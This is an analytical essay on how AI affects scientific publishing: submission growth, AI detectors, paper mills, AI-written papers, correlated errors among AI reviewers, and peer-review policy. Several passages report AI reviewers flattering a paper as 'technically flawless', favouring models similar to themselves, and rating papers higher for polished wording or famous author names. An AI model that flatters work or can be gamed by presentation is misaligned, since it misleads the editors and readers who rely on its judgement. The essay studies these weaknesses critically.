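Now AI tools bring in another 4,000 papers, of which 200 are sound, and the reviewers are as accurate as before. They accept 320 of the 400 sound papers and 920 of the 4,600 unsound ones. Only 26% of the papers the journal publishes are now sound. To bring that share back to half, the reviewers would have to accept no more than 7% of the unsound papers.

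If the journal has room for only 320 papers and picks them at random from those the reviewers passed, it will publish about 83 sound ones, compared with 160 before submissions surged. Readers would get about half as many sound papers even though authors had submitted twice as many.

Assuming that accuracy stays fixed is optimistic, because the reviewers have five times as much to read. If haste lowered their pass rate for sound papers to 70% and raised it for unsound ones to 30%, the sound share of accepted papers would fall to 17%. If accuracy did stay fixed and a fifth of the new papers were sound, like the old ones, half of the accepted papers would still be sound however many arrived. The outcome therefore depends on whether the new papers are worse than the old ones and whether reviewers can read them all with the same care.

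### Growth in submissions and in reviewing

Submissions have grown quickly almost everywhere that reports submission numbers. The figures below come from Boboris for arXiv, Achim for the two publishers, *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Bhargava, Bana and colleagues, 2026) for *Management Science*, and *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) for AAAI, a large AI conference.

| | Period | Submissions | Growth |
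|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | September 2024 to September 2026 | 20,569 to 40,363 a month | 96% |
| AAAI | 2025 to 2026 | to nearly 29,000 | about 100% |
| NeurIPS | 2023 to 2025 | 12,343 to 21,575 | 75% |
| Springer Nature | 2024 to 2025 | to 3.1 million | over 30% |
| *Management Science* | 2024 to 2025 | 4,710 to 5,735 | 22% |
| Elsevier | 2024 to 2025 | 3.5 to 4.2 million | about 20% |

AI writing tools do not explain all of this growth. NeurIPS and AAAI serve a field that was expanding anyway, and arXiv's monthly total had already doubled between 2016 and 2024, although it doubled again in the next two years.

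The supply of reviews has not grown to match. Achim cites data from a large submission system in which invitations to review more than doubled between 2018 and 2024, but the share accepted fell from 43% to 22%, so editors got roughly the same number of reviews. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an editor reports inviting about five people to get two reviews. AAAI, by contrast, tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 members, though Verma notes that early-career researchers do much of this work.

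Delays can grow much faster than submissions. Bhargava and colleagues use a standard queueing formula, in which the expected response time is

T = 1 / (μ − λ),

where λ is the rate at which papers arrive and μ is the rate at which the journal can handle them. A journal that receives 80% of what it can handle has some slack. If submissions rise by 22%, as they did at *Management Science*, the load reaches 97.6% of capacity and the response time becomes about eight times as long. Real editors would not let this happen. They would recruit more people, reject more papers unread, or ask for quicker reviews.

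### One journal's submissions

The best evidence on whether the extra papers are worse comes from *Organization Science*, a leading management journal. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 6,957 first submissions to the journal since January 2021. The journal received 42% more submissions in 2024 and 2025 than in the two preceding years. AI-assisted papers accounted for the rise, while papers with little or no AI writing became less common.

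Gartenberg and colleagues ran each abstract through Pangram, a program that scores text from 0% (fully human) to 100% (fully AI-generated). They compared the scores with editors' decisions on papers submitted after ChatGPT's release.

| AI score of the abstract | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
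| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with scores above 30% made up a quarter of submissions but only 11% of the papers that editors invited for revision. So the additional papers were worse by the journal's standards, as in the worked example, but the editors didn't let through a fixed share of them. They seem to have recognised most of the weak ones, probably without knowing that AI had written them.

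The prose also became harder to read. By January 2026 the average score on a standard readability formula was 1.28 standard deviations lower than five years earlier, and papers with more AI writing scored worse. Such formulas give higher scores to shorter words and sentences, so they measure little about the quality of the research. But the lower scores suggest that AI had not made these papers more polished in a way that could mislead an editor.

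It isn't clear that using AI made the research worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer predicted the decision. Researchers who write weak papers may rely on AI more. Many of the additional submissions came from business schools that had responded strongly to a ranking based on publication counts, which suggests that AI made it easier to act on an existing incentive. *In defense of more and better AI* (Thiel, 2026) replies that AI is not the root of every problem in academic work and could remove old barriers if people use it well.

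*Organization Science* kept its standards by using more labor, going from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, all volunteers. Some deputy editors handled more than 250 manuscripts a year. Rejected papers can still be published elsewhere. Gartenberg and colleagues found that 1.9% of the rejected papers with the highest AI scores had appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8% of those with the lowest. That is only about eight papers, but it is consistent with the concern that weak papers end up at the journals whose editors have the least time.

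Other journals seem to be rejecting more papers. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a publishing blog, reported that rejections without review rose by 72% between 2022 and 2025, while total decisions rose by 43%. It is harder to tell whether decisions have stayed as accurate. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an analysis of 18,787 submissions in which acceptance became a weaker predictor of later citations. This could mean reviewers are choosing less well, or that citations have become a worse measure of quality.

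### How detectors work and err

Pangram is a neural network trained on human and AI-written text. Its makers trained it especially to avoid labeling human writing as AI-written. Gartenberg and colleagues report that in independent tests in 2025, it flagged fewer than one human text in a thousand and missed between 0.5% and 4% of AI texts. In their own check, Pangram classed nearly all the submissions from before ChatGPT as human.

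A program with this error rate is good enough to measure trends but can still harm individuals. If arXiv ran it on a month's 40,363 submissions, up to 40 authors could be wrongly accused. Other detectors have done far worse. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on English essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors attributed 61% of the essays to AI. Text detectors also can't find AI use in the analysis. Even if a person rewrote every sentence of the Parkinson's paper by hand, an agent could still have chosen which patients to leave out.

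Researchers can also estimate AI use without judging individual papers. Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* describes a study in which researchers checked more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for sudden increases in words such as "delves" and "underscores". They concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. The figure is a minimum because authors can use AI without leaving such words behind, and more will do so as the words become known as signs of AI.

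A low overall rate needs careful interpretation because false positives could account for much of it. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 195 of 7,251 articles. A detector that wrongly flagged one human text in a hundred would flag about 70 of those articles even if nobody had used AI.

Asking authors whether they used AI doesn't work much better. Only six of those 195 articles disclosed that a language model had helped write them. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) found that journals' rules on AI had not stopped the growth of AI-assisted writing.

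### Paper mills

Paper mills were mass-producing claims before ChatGPT. These businesses write fake or worthless papers and sell authorship to researchers who need publications. In 2025 Reese Richardson and colleagues estimated in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the number of suspected paper-mill articles had been doubling every 1.5 years, compared with 3.3 years for retractions and 15 years for all scientific articles. At those rates, suspected paper-mill articles more than quadruple in the time retractions take to double.

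Paper mills could get articles published without fooling careful reviewers. Richardson and colleagues examined *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names each article's editor, and found that 45 editors had handled 1.3% of its articles but 30% of those it later retracted. Some editors and authors appeared to be working together. Elsewhere, mills used special issues, which guest editors control. The publisher Wiley retracted more than 11,300 articles from its Hindawi journals in about two years, many of them from special issues.

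In the worked example, this is like a group of reviewers who pass every paper from certain authors. Hiring more reviewers would not have helped, but records of who approved what exposed the pattern. AI makes paper mills' output cheaper and harder to recognise. To avoid plagiarism checks, older mills ran copied text through software that replaced words with synonyms, which turned "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness". Investigators found thousands of papers by searching for such phrases, but a language model can paraphrase without leaving them.

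### AI-written papers under review

In *Nature* in 2026, Chris Lu and colleagues described the AI Scientist, a system that proposes an idea in machine learning, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper. They submitted three of its papers to a workshop at the ICLR conference in 2025. The organisers had agreed to the test, and reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average needed for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned.

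This was a milestone for automation but a weak test of reviewers. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so one acceptance in three was below the usual rate, and people had picked the three papers from a larger set. The accepted paper reported an idea that had not worked, and the workshop welcomed such results. Lu and colleagues thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. They also found mistakes in the references, including a well-known type of neural network credited to the wrong researcher.

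In a harder test in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS papers and had the original authors judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Another attempt at one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two papers are a small sample, and the authors may have favored their own answers. But they had spent months on the same questions, so they could see faults that an ordinary reviewer with a few hours would probably miss. No journal could give every submission such an expert review.

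Reviewers also miss faults that take no expertise to find, such as the invented references at NeurIPS. Software could easily remove most of these, but the remaining errors will be harder to find. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from AI tools that search for real papers and found that these tools almost never invent one. They did sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it does not support, and somebody has to read the paper to discover that.

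### Making claims costly again

From 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit because moderators spend time on them too. The Insider, a Russian news site, quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If so, a limit that most researchers will never reach could still help a good deal. But it applies only to the person who uploads the paper, and the astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns uploading. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap, and it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect properly.

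Several journals and conferences have introduced similar limits. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, argues that a limit can also improve what authors send. Suppose an author has *M* manuscripts whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and may submit only *K* of them. If the author picks the best, their average value is

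1 − (*K* + 1) / (2(*M* + 1)).

Suppose the quality of an author's manuscripts is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the author can tell which are best. If the author writes ten and submits them all, their average quality is 0.5. If the journal limits each author to two submissions, the author sends the best two, and the average rises to 0.86. If AI lets the same author write twenty manuscripts, the average rises to 0.93, so the journal benefits from the extra output without having to read more submissions.

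This works only if authors know which of their papers are best. They are bad at predicting acceptance. At one computer science conference, the median author gave their paper a 70% chance when the true rate was about 25%. But Lawford also cites a study of another conference in which authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did.

In the worked example, suppose a limit reduces the 4,000 additional papers to 1,000. If authors keep all 200 sound ones, the sound share of accepted papers returns to 50%. If they choose at random, only 50 of the 1,000 are sound, and the share reaches 36%.

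A submission fee also makes submitting papers costly again, but Lawford points out that it deters authors with small budgets as well as those with weak papers. *California Management Review* introduced a fee in September 2026 after finding that its submission limits had not been enough. This finding is one of the few reports so far on how well limits work.

Both measures depend on each person having only one identity, but a paper mill can submit under a hundred names. arXiv made this harder in January 2026, when it began requiring first-time authors to be endorsed by an established arXiv author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026).

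arXiv also punishes carelessness. Since May 2026 it has banned authors for a year if a paper contains what its scientific director, quoted in CERN Courier (2026), calls "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output. An invented reference counts, as does a leftover remark from the chatbot. Afterwards the author must get each paper through peer review elsewhere before posting it, which passes some of the work on to journals. Integrity experts told Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that the rule may be impossible to police at scale. It does have the advantage of costing careful authors nothing, whether or not they use AI. But it will catch fewer people as tools stop leaving such traces, and a false result with perfect references is in no danger.

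In August 2025, editors of the English Wikipedia agreed that administrators could delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs of unreviewed AI writing, such as non-existent sources or a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user. In March 2026, they banned AI-generated article text, except for light copyediting and translation. Fast deletion means volunteers no longer have to debate for a week about an article that took a minute to produce, though it doesn't make such articles harder to write. It is unclear how much AI text still gets through, because editors can act only on what they recognise.

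The maintainers of curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data, instead stopped paying people to report security flaws at the end of January 2026. They had offered the payments since 2019. According to Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, more than 15% of reports used to describe a real flaw, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. His small team therefore had to read over twenty reports to find one flaw, up from fewer than seven. Many of the false reports were fluent, AI-generated descriptions of code that did not exist.

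By the spring, Stenberg was saying that the junk had largely disappeared, but that good reports, many written with AI help, were arriving so fast that they took him hours every day. Ending the payments may have driven off people who were only after money, but AI tools were also getting much better at finding real flaws, so the change cannot be attributed to ending the payments alone. The maintainers had more to read than before, though most of it now deserved their attention.

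### Making checking cheaper

The social network X combines machine writing with human judgement in its Community Notes programme. Users write short corrections to posts, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. AI systems have been able to write notes since July 2025, but only people's ratings decide which notes appear. In a field test that Haiwen Li and Michiel Bakker reported in 2026, an AI system wrote about 1,600 notes. Raters with different political views judged them more favourably, on average, than human-written notes on the same posts.

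X also makes AI writers earn the right to submit notes, and they can lose it if people rate their notes badly. This restores a deterrent to submitting useless notes, because each one reduces how much the writer may submit later. The system works for notes of two or three sentences, which a rater can compare with a linked source in a minute. The same raters could not judge 40 pages on Parkinson's disease, and they may also find a false note helpful.

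Conferences have tried using AI to write reviews. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI used a system built on GPT-5 to write one review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day. These reviews were clearly labelled and gave no score, and every paper also had at least two human reviews. In a survey that Verma describes, participants preferred the AI reviews for technical accuracy and suggestions, but complained that they made too much of minor problems. About half of the committee members and chairs who answered thought the AI had found issues that people would have missed. One in seven changed their assessment of a paper because of it.

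These are opinions, and nobody reported how many of the AI's criticisms were correct. The pilot also gave people more to read. Generating criticisms took almost no effort, but someone still had to decide which ones mattered.

The AI models tested so far are poor at deciding which papers to accept. Verma's team asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers submitted to a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two, including GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The researchers had not given the models a target acceptance rate, which human reviewers usually know, but a reviewer that accepts nearly everything still does little to filter out unsound papers.

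Many reviewers already use AI without being asked. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) cites a finding that AI generated 21% of the reviews for one major AI conference. At *Organization Science*, reviews with more AI writing focused more on theory and less on data. Using AI saves the reviewer time but gives the editor less information. Reviewers who consult the same model may also share its mistakes.

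In the 2025 ICLR trial run by Nitya Thakkar and colleagues, AI feedback improved reviews without replacing the reviewers. The system commented on more than 20,000 reviews, pointing out vague, mistaken or rude remarks. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average. Authors and reviewers then wrote longer replies to each other, but the share of papers accepted did not change significantly. The trial is the strongest evidence on any of these responses because it assigned the feedback at random, but it showed better explanations rather than faster or more accurate decisions.

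Checks that software can complete without an expert save more time. A journal could look up every reference, rerun the authors' code, and check proofs with a proof assistant before anyone reads the paper. If such checks removed 70% of the unsound papers in the worked example and 2% of the sound ones, reviewers would receive 1,772 papers instead of 5,000. If reviewers were as accurate as before, 53% of the papers they accepted would be sound, slightly more than before submissions surged.

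That calculation assumes that the unsound papers that pass the software's checks are no harder for reviewers to judge than the ones it removed, but they would probably be harder. The Parkinson's paper could have genuine references and code that reproduces every number, and its comparison would still be wrong because of the missing frail patients. Software can give the neurologist more time, but she still has to read the paper to notice this.

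## Whether AI sources and reviewers make the same mistakes

An editor who sends the Parkinson's paper to three reviewers hopes that one of them will notice what the others miss. She has a fair chance if she picks a neurologist, a statistician and a pharmacologist. Three AI reviewers that run on the same model may all fail to notice that frail patients are missing, and so may three people who consult the same chatbot before they write. Condorcet's theorem assumes independent errors, so it would then give no reason to trust their majority verdict.

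### How correlation shrinks a panel

Statisticians describe how closely two reviewers' errors go together with a correlation, *r*. It is 0 if one reviewer's errors tell us nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always make the same errors. Suppose *n* equally accurate reviewers each score a paper, and every pair has the same *r*. Their average score is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

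independent reviewers. If one reviewer's error has variance σ², the average of *n* independent reviewers has an error variance of σ²/n. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r, because the other reviewers partly repeat each error instead of cancelling it.

| Correlation between errors | 3 reviewers count as | 10 reviewers count as | 100 reviewers count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
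| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

If the correlation between AI reviewers' errors is *r*, any number of them is equivalent to at most 1/*r* independent reviewers. At a correlation of 0.5, a journal could run a thousand AI reviewers and still have the equivalent of fewer than two independent ones.

Correlation limits the accuracy of majority votes in a similar way. If eleven reviewers are each right 70% of the time and judge independently, their majority verdict is right 92% of the time. If they instead share a single judgement on half of all papers and judge independently on the rest (*r* = 0.5), the majority is right 81% of the time. With a thousand reviewers it would be right 85% of the time, because the shared judgements would still be right only 70% of the time.

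To measure *r*, researchers need cases where they know the right answer. If two reviewers each misjudge 20% of papers and their errors are independent, both will misjudge the same 4%. If both misjudge the same 10% instead, *r* is (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.20 × 0.80), or 0.375. Their overall rate of agreement isn't enough to measure *r*, since two good reviewers agree mostly because both are right.

### How often language models are wrong together

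Multiple-choice tests have known answers, so researchers have used them to compare the errors of many models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had guessed among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to nearly every question they both got wrong.

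More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different developers. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025, using a measure that accounts for how often two accurate models agree because both are right. They also found that a language model judging other models' answers gives higher scores to models similar to itself. If the Parkinson's agent and the AI reviewer run on related models, the reviewer may approve the paper partly because it would have made the same choices.

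Some of this agreement is less worrying than it looks. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong on a test of more than 12,000. On seven of these questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer. But in some cases the models agreed because the question or its official answer was faulty. As models improve, faulty questions will account for a larger share of their remaining "errors", so strong models may look more correlated than they are.

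Agreement on wrong answers also differs from *r*. Two models might rarely fail on the same question but give the same wrong answer whenever they do. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for both by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer, out of all the cases where at least one of them is wrong.

The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study estimating that a panel of nine AI judges had an effective number of about two independent votes. By the formula above, that corresponds to an *r* of about 0.44, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the panel above 2.3 independent votes. The figure applies to those nine models on the questions they judged, and a panel that reviews papers could do better or worse.

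### What AI reviewers criticise

Kim and colleagues, whose study showed how little human reviewers of the same paper overlap, mainly wanted to compare human reviewers with AI reviewers. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms for correctness, importance and evidence. The AI reviewers ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They could read the papers' supplementary files and code and search the web, but not the publishers' sites, where they might have found the published reviews. Each made at most five criticisms per paper.

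| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the top-rated human, but more of their correct criticisms mattered. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2's lead over the top-rated human was statistically significant. The AI reviewers' limit of five criticisms may have helped them, because the human reviewers made nearly nine each, and every minor remark lowered a reviewer's average. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's review at least equal to the top-rated human's in 48.6% of cases.

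About 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper, and the scientists judged roughly 82% of these to be correct. An AI reviewer can therefore find problems that three human reviewers missed. But the AI reviewers also repeated one another more than people did. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another, and found that 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% of the pairs from two people.

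The sevenfold gap exaggerates the difference, because longer reviews produce more pairs of points to compare. Two people who each make nine points and have three in common match on 3 of 81 pairs, or 4%. Two AI reviewers who each make four points and have three in common match on 3 of 16, or 19%. The AI reviewers in this example still overlap more, with three-quarters of their points in common compared with a third for the people.

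An editor who replaced one of three human reviewers with an AI would lose little variety. On average, an AI reviewer made 27% of the points a given human made, about as many as a second human did. Replacing all three people would lose more variety. Three AI reviewers together commented on most of the same parts of the paper as a human reviewer, but made only 46% of the points that the human made.

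None of these percentages measures *r*. Two reviewers who both point out a real flaw overlap without either making an error. If both fail to notice the frail patients, they share a serious error, but it doesn't count as overlap because neither mentions it. A panel could therefore have high overlap and a low *r*, or the reverse.

The scientists' comments come closer to showing shared errors. Kim and colleagues sorted them into 16 recurring weaknesses of AI reviewers. The most common was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis, although teams at CERN normally keep that material internal. Another common mistake was to complain that a paper lacked something it contained. If three AI reviewers all make such a complaint, an editor outside the field may take it for a consensus.

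### What they all miss

Planting errors in papers can show which mistakes every reviewer misses. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to general-purpose models and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors, and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and they all missed the other seven.

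If every error had been equally hard to spot and the systems had missed them independently, the chance that all eleven listed systems would miss a given error would have been less than one in 6,000. Yet all eleven missed the same seven errors. In each case, Litvak had removed information from the paper rather than adding a mistake. One paper, for instance, no longer stated that its authors had reported all their measures, which left open the possibility that they had reported only the ones that worked. The Parkinson's paper has a similar fault, because some patients are missing from its comparison.

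Litvak used Claude to help build the test and checked only some of the planted errors by hand, so a few may be faulty. He also did not measure false alarms. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many must have been repeats, and some may have identified real faults in the original papers, but an editor who wanted all 93 errors they caught would have to sort through all the comments.

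Newer models miss far fewer errors on at least one test. A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 models the medical papers in which Schroter had planted errors in 2008. According to Geekweek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, while the human reviewers had found less than a third. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human reviewers, who were not asked to list every error and may have stopped once they found a reason to reject the paper. But because the best model missed only 4% of the errors, a second model could miss few of the same ones. It remains unclear whether reviewers do as well on errors that were not planted.

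### Similar scores and better reviews

Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI, used three AI reviewers built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each reviewer scored all 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6, and the average correlation between pairs of reviewers was 0.48 (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*).

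Part of the 0.48 correlation comes from real differences between good and bad papers, which all three reviewers should detect, so it would be wrong to put 0.48 into the formula for the effective number. The organisers had also given all three reviewers the same instructions, which the organisers had adjusted to match human scores at an earlier conference. Nobody can tell how much of the agreement was shared error without knowing which papers were sound.

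The three reviewers differed greatly in generosity, with average scores of 2.3 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude and 4.2 from Gemini. An organiser can easily correct for this by comparing each score with that reviewer's average. Flattery of particular papers is harder to correct. Gemini called one submission groundbreaking and "technically flawless", but a human expert suspected that its authors had reported only their positive results.

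The strongest claim for AI reviewers comes from a Harvard study, King and Worthington's *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026). They took reviews from a service that pays academics to comment on colleagues' drafts before submission. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that they compared 134 of these reviews with Claude Opus's reviews of the same papers. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, rated the AI review higher every time. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of their rankings.

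King and Worthington had expected to find support for human reviewing, which makes the result more credible. But the human judgements covered only ten pairs, and the AI judge may have favoured the AI reviews because it had similar preferences. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, argue that when an AI judge calls a review analytical and a human committee calls one high quality, they are judging different things. It is also easier to judge whether a review is helpful than whether it missed a fault in the paper.

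In *The Machine Starts*, the political scientist Paul Musgrave says he thinks the study is provocative but overclaimed. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts it as a limited demonstration that AI can help authors improve papers, but wants an accountable editor and trusted human reviewers to decide what to publish. Other comparisons of AI and human reviews have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite one in which human reports on 119 *BMJ Open* articles were more detailed and varied than ChatGPT's. In another, two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria without knowing which reviews came from AI.

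Improving a draft and deciding whether it deserves publication may require different abilities. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o score finance papers presented at conferences in 2024, then checked which ones the three leading finance journals published within two years. The model's scores for correctness and clear writing helped to predict publication, but its scores for originality and importance did not. GPT-5 had the same weakness, so a panel of the two models would be no better at recognising an important paper than either alone. However, both models come from OpenAI, and only about 18 of the papers had appeared in those journals. Publication also depends on human referees, who have rejected papers that later became classics.

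### One AI report for every reviewer

Human reviewers also become less independent if they all read the same AI report. The economist Joshua Gans models this problem in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (2026), starting from the idea that a human review is valuable for what it adds to the AI's assessment. Reviewers who read that assessment first may write better individual reports, but they may also look into the same issues, copy the same mistakes and neglect the same parts of the paper. The editor can then learn less than if the reviewers had worked separately.

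Reading an AI report can help each reviewer find more errors, yet leave two reviewers finding fewer between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the report identifies half of a paper's errors and the editor always sees it. A reviewer who hasn't read the report finds 30% of the remaining errors, while one who has read it finds 40%, because it saves time on routine checks. Two reviewers who haven't read it and work independently find an average of 51% between them. Two who have read it follow up the same leads and find the same 40%.

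| Who reads the AI report | Share of the remaining errors that the two reviewers find | Share of all errors that the editor learns about |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reviewer | 51% | 75.5% |
| One reviewer | 58% | 79% |
| Both reviewers | 40% | 70% |

Each reviewer does better with the AI's report, but the editor learns least when both have it. Giving it to only one reviewer combines the AI's help with an independent reading by the other. This ranking could change with other numbers. Giving the report to both would be best if it helped them enough, or if they still investigated different things after reading it.

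Gans also considers reviewers who already use AI privately. If their chatbots make similar errors, an official report may help by giving reviewers less reason to consult them. Providing the report only after the reviews are submitted does not fully protect independence, because reviewers who know what it will cover may leave those issues to it.

Many reviewers already use AI privately. TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* cites a survey of about 1,600 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, in which more than half said they used AI when assessing papers. It also reports that two Italian researchers, Giovanni Tripepi and Maria Fusaro, received two identical reviews of a paper. Tripepi concluded that both reviewers had used the same AI system and complained to the journal, whose editor discarded the reviews and looked for new reviewers. The duplication would have been much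 harder to spot if the reviews had shared the same reasoning but not the same wording.

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small trial that suggests how a shared report can hide disagreement. Four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers, who had worked separately, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only one paper and different reviewers, the narrower spread could be chance. But an editor who saw only the first set of scores would not have known that someone might strongly object.

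Gans suggests a test that does not require knowing which papers are good. A journal could randomly decide whether neither, one or both of a paper's reviewers see the AI report, then compare how much the reviewers disagree. Reviewers may also agree more because they are better informed, so less disagreement would not by itself show that sharing the report was harmful. The journal would need Gans's model to interpret the results.

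### When presentation sways the reviewers

Shared errors do more damage when authors can exploit them. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) shows that AI reviewers rate a paper higher when its abstract is better worded, even if the science is the same. On a ten-point scale, ratings rose by an average of 1.31 points for one model and 0.88 for another. Scores for soundness rose too. Lu and colleagues also cite a study in which some models rated papers higher when they were attributed to prominent authors and institutions.

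People have the same weaknesses, as Huber's experiment with a Nobel laureate's name showed. However, an author who impresses one human reviewer with fine prose still has to impress the next one. If many journals used the same AI reviewer, wording that misled it at one journal could mislead it at all of them.

### Whether research becomes narrower

If the same few systems also suggest topics, analyse data and review the results, they could affect what scientists study. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that this could produce scientific "monocultures". Researchers might come to prefer questions and methods that suit AI and wrongly believe they were exploring every possibility. Messeri and Crockett also worried that people would regard an AI system as objective, although its training data reflect particular points of view. A field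 could then understand its subject less well even as it published more papers.

Qianyue Hao and colleagues provided some evidence in *Nature* in 2026. They examined 41.3 million natural science papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a range of topics about 4.6% narrower and led to 22% less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards established topics with plenty of data.

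Their data go back decades and include many kinds of machine learning, so most of the effect cannot come from chatbots, let alone AI reviewers. More ambitious scientists may also have taken up AI earlier, which would explain some of their success. A 4.6% reduction is modest, though it could matter if the missing topics would have led to unexpected findings.

Reviewers influence which topics authors study, because authors adapt to what reviewers reward. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman distinguishes checks for basic integrity, such as whether references exist, from checks that use a particular research practice as a sign of quality. Preregistration is useful in a drug trial, but if an AI reviewer rewarded it everywhere, authors might give up exploratory work they could not plan in advance.

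King and Worthington also warn that AI reviews could push science towards similar arguments and conclusions, and King asks whether OpenAI and Anthropic should decide what counts as good science. Yet under one policy they consider realistic, journals would do without routine human reviews. Editors would instead judge a paper from the author's response to an AI review generated with the journal's official prompt. Musgrave describes a worry that such prompts would make permanent whichever views dominated a discipline when its journals adopted them.

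### Whether varying the reviewers helps

Defenders of AI reviewing can reply that human reviewers also share training, fashions and blind spots. For decades, psychologists reviewed one another's papers without objecting to samples that were far too small, and replication projects later showed the consequences. None of the studies described here measured *r* for people and AI systems on the same errors, so we can't tell from them which kind of panel is more independent. But human blind spots differ somewhat between disciplines and generations, and no single person reviews for thousands of journals.

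An editor can also choose AI reviewers that differ from one another. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors, while combining models from different developers raised the number found from 71 to 91. This is good evidence that variety helps when the aim is to find errors, because only one system has to flag each error and a person can then check whether the error is real.

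The additional reviewers must be competent as well as different. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested systems on errors inserted into astrophysics and machine-learning papers. The best systems found between 61% and 81% of the errors, but two reviewers specially trained on machine-learning papers found less than 3% even in their own field. Adding one of those two would catch almost no additional errors and would leave people with more comments to read.

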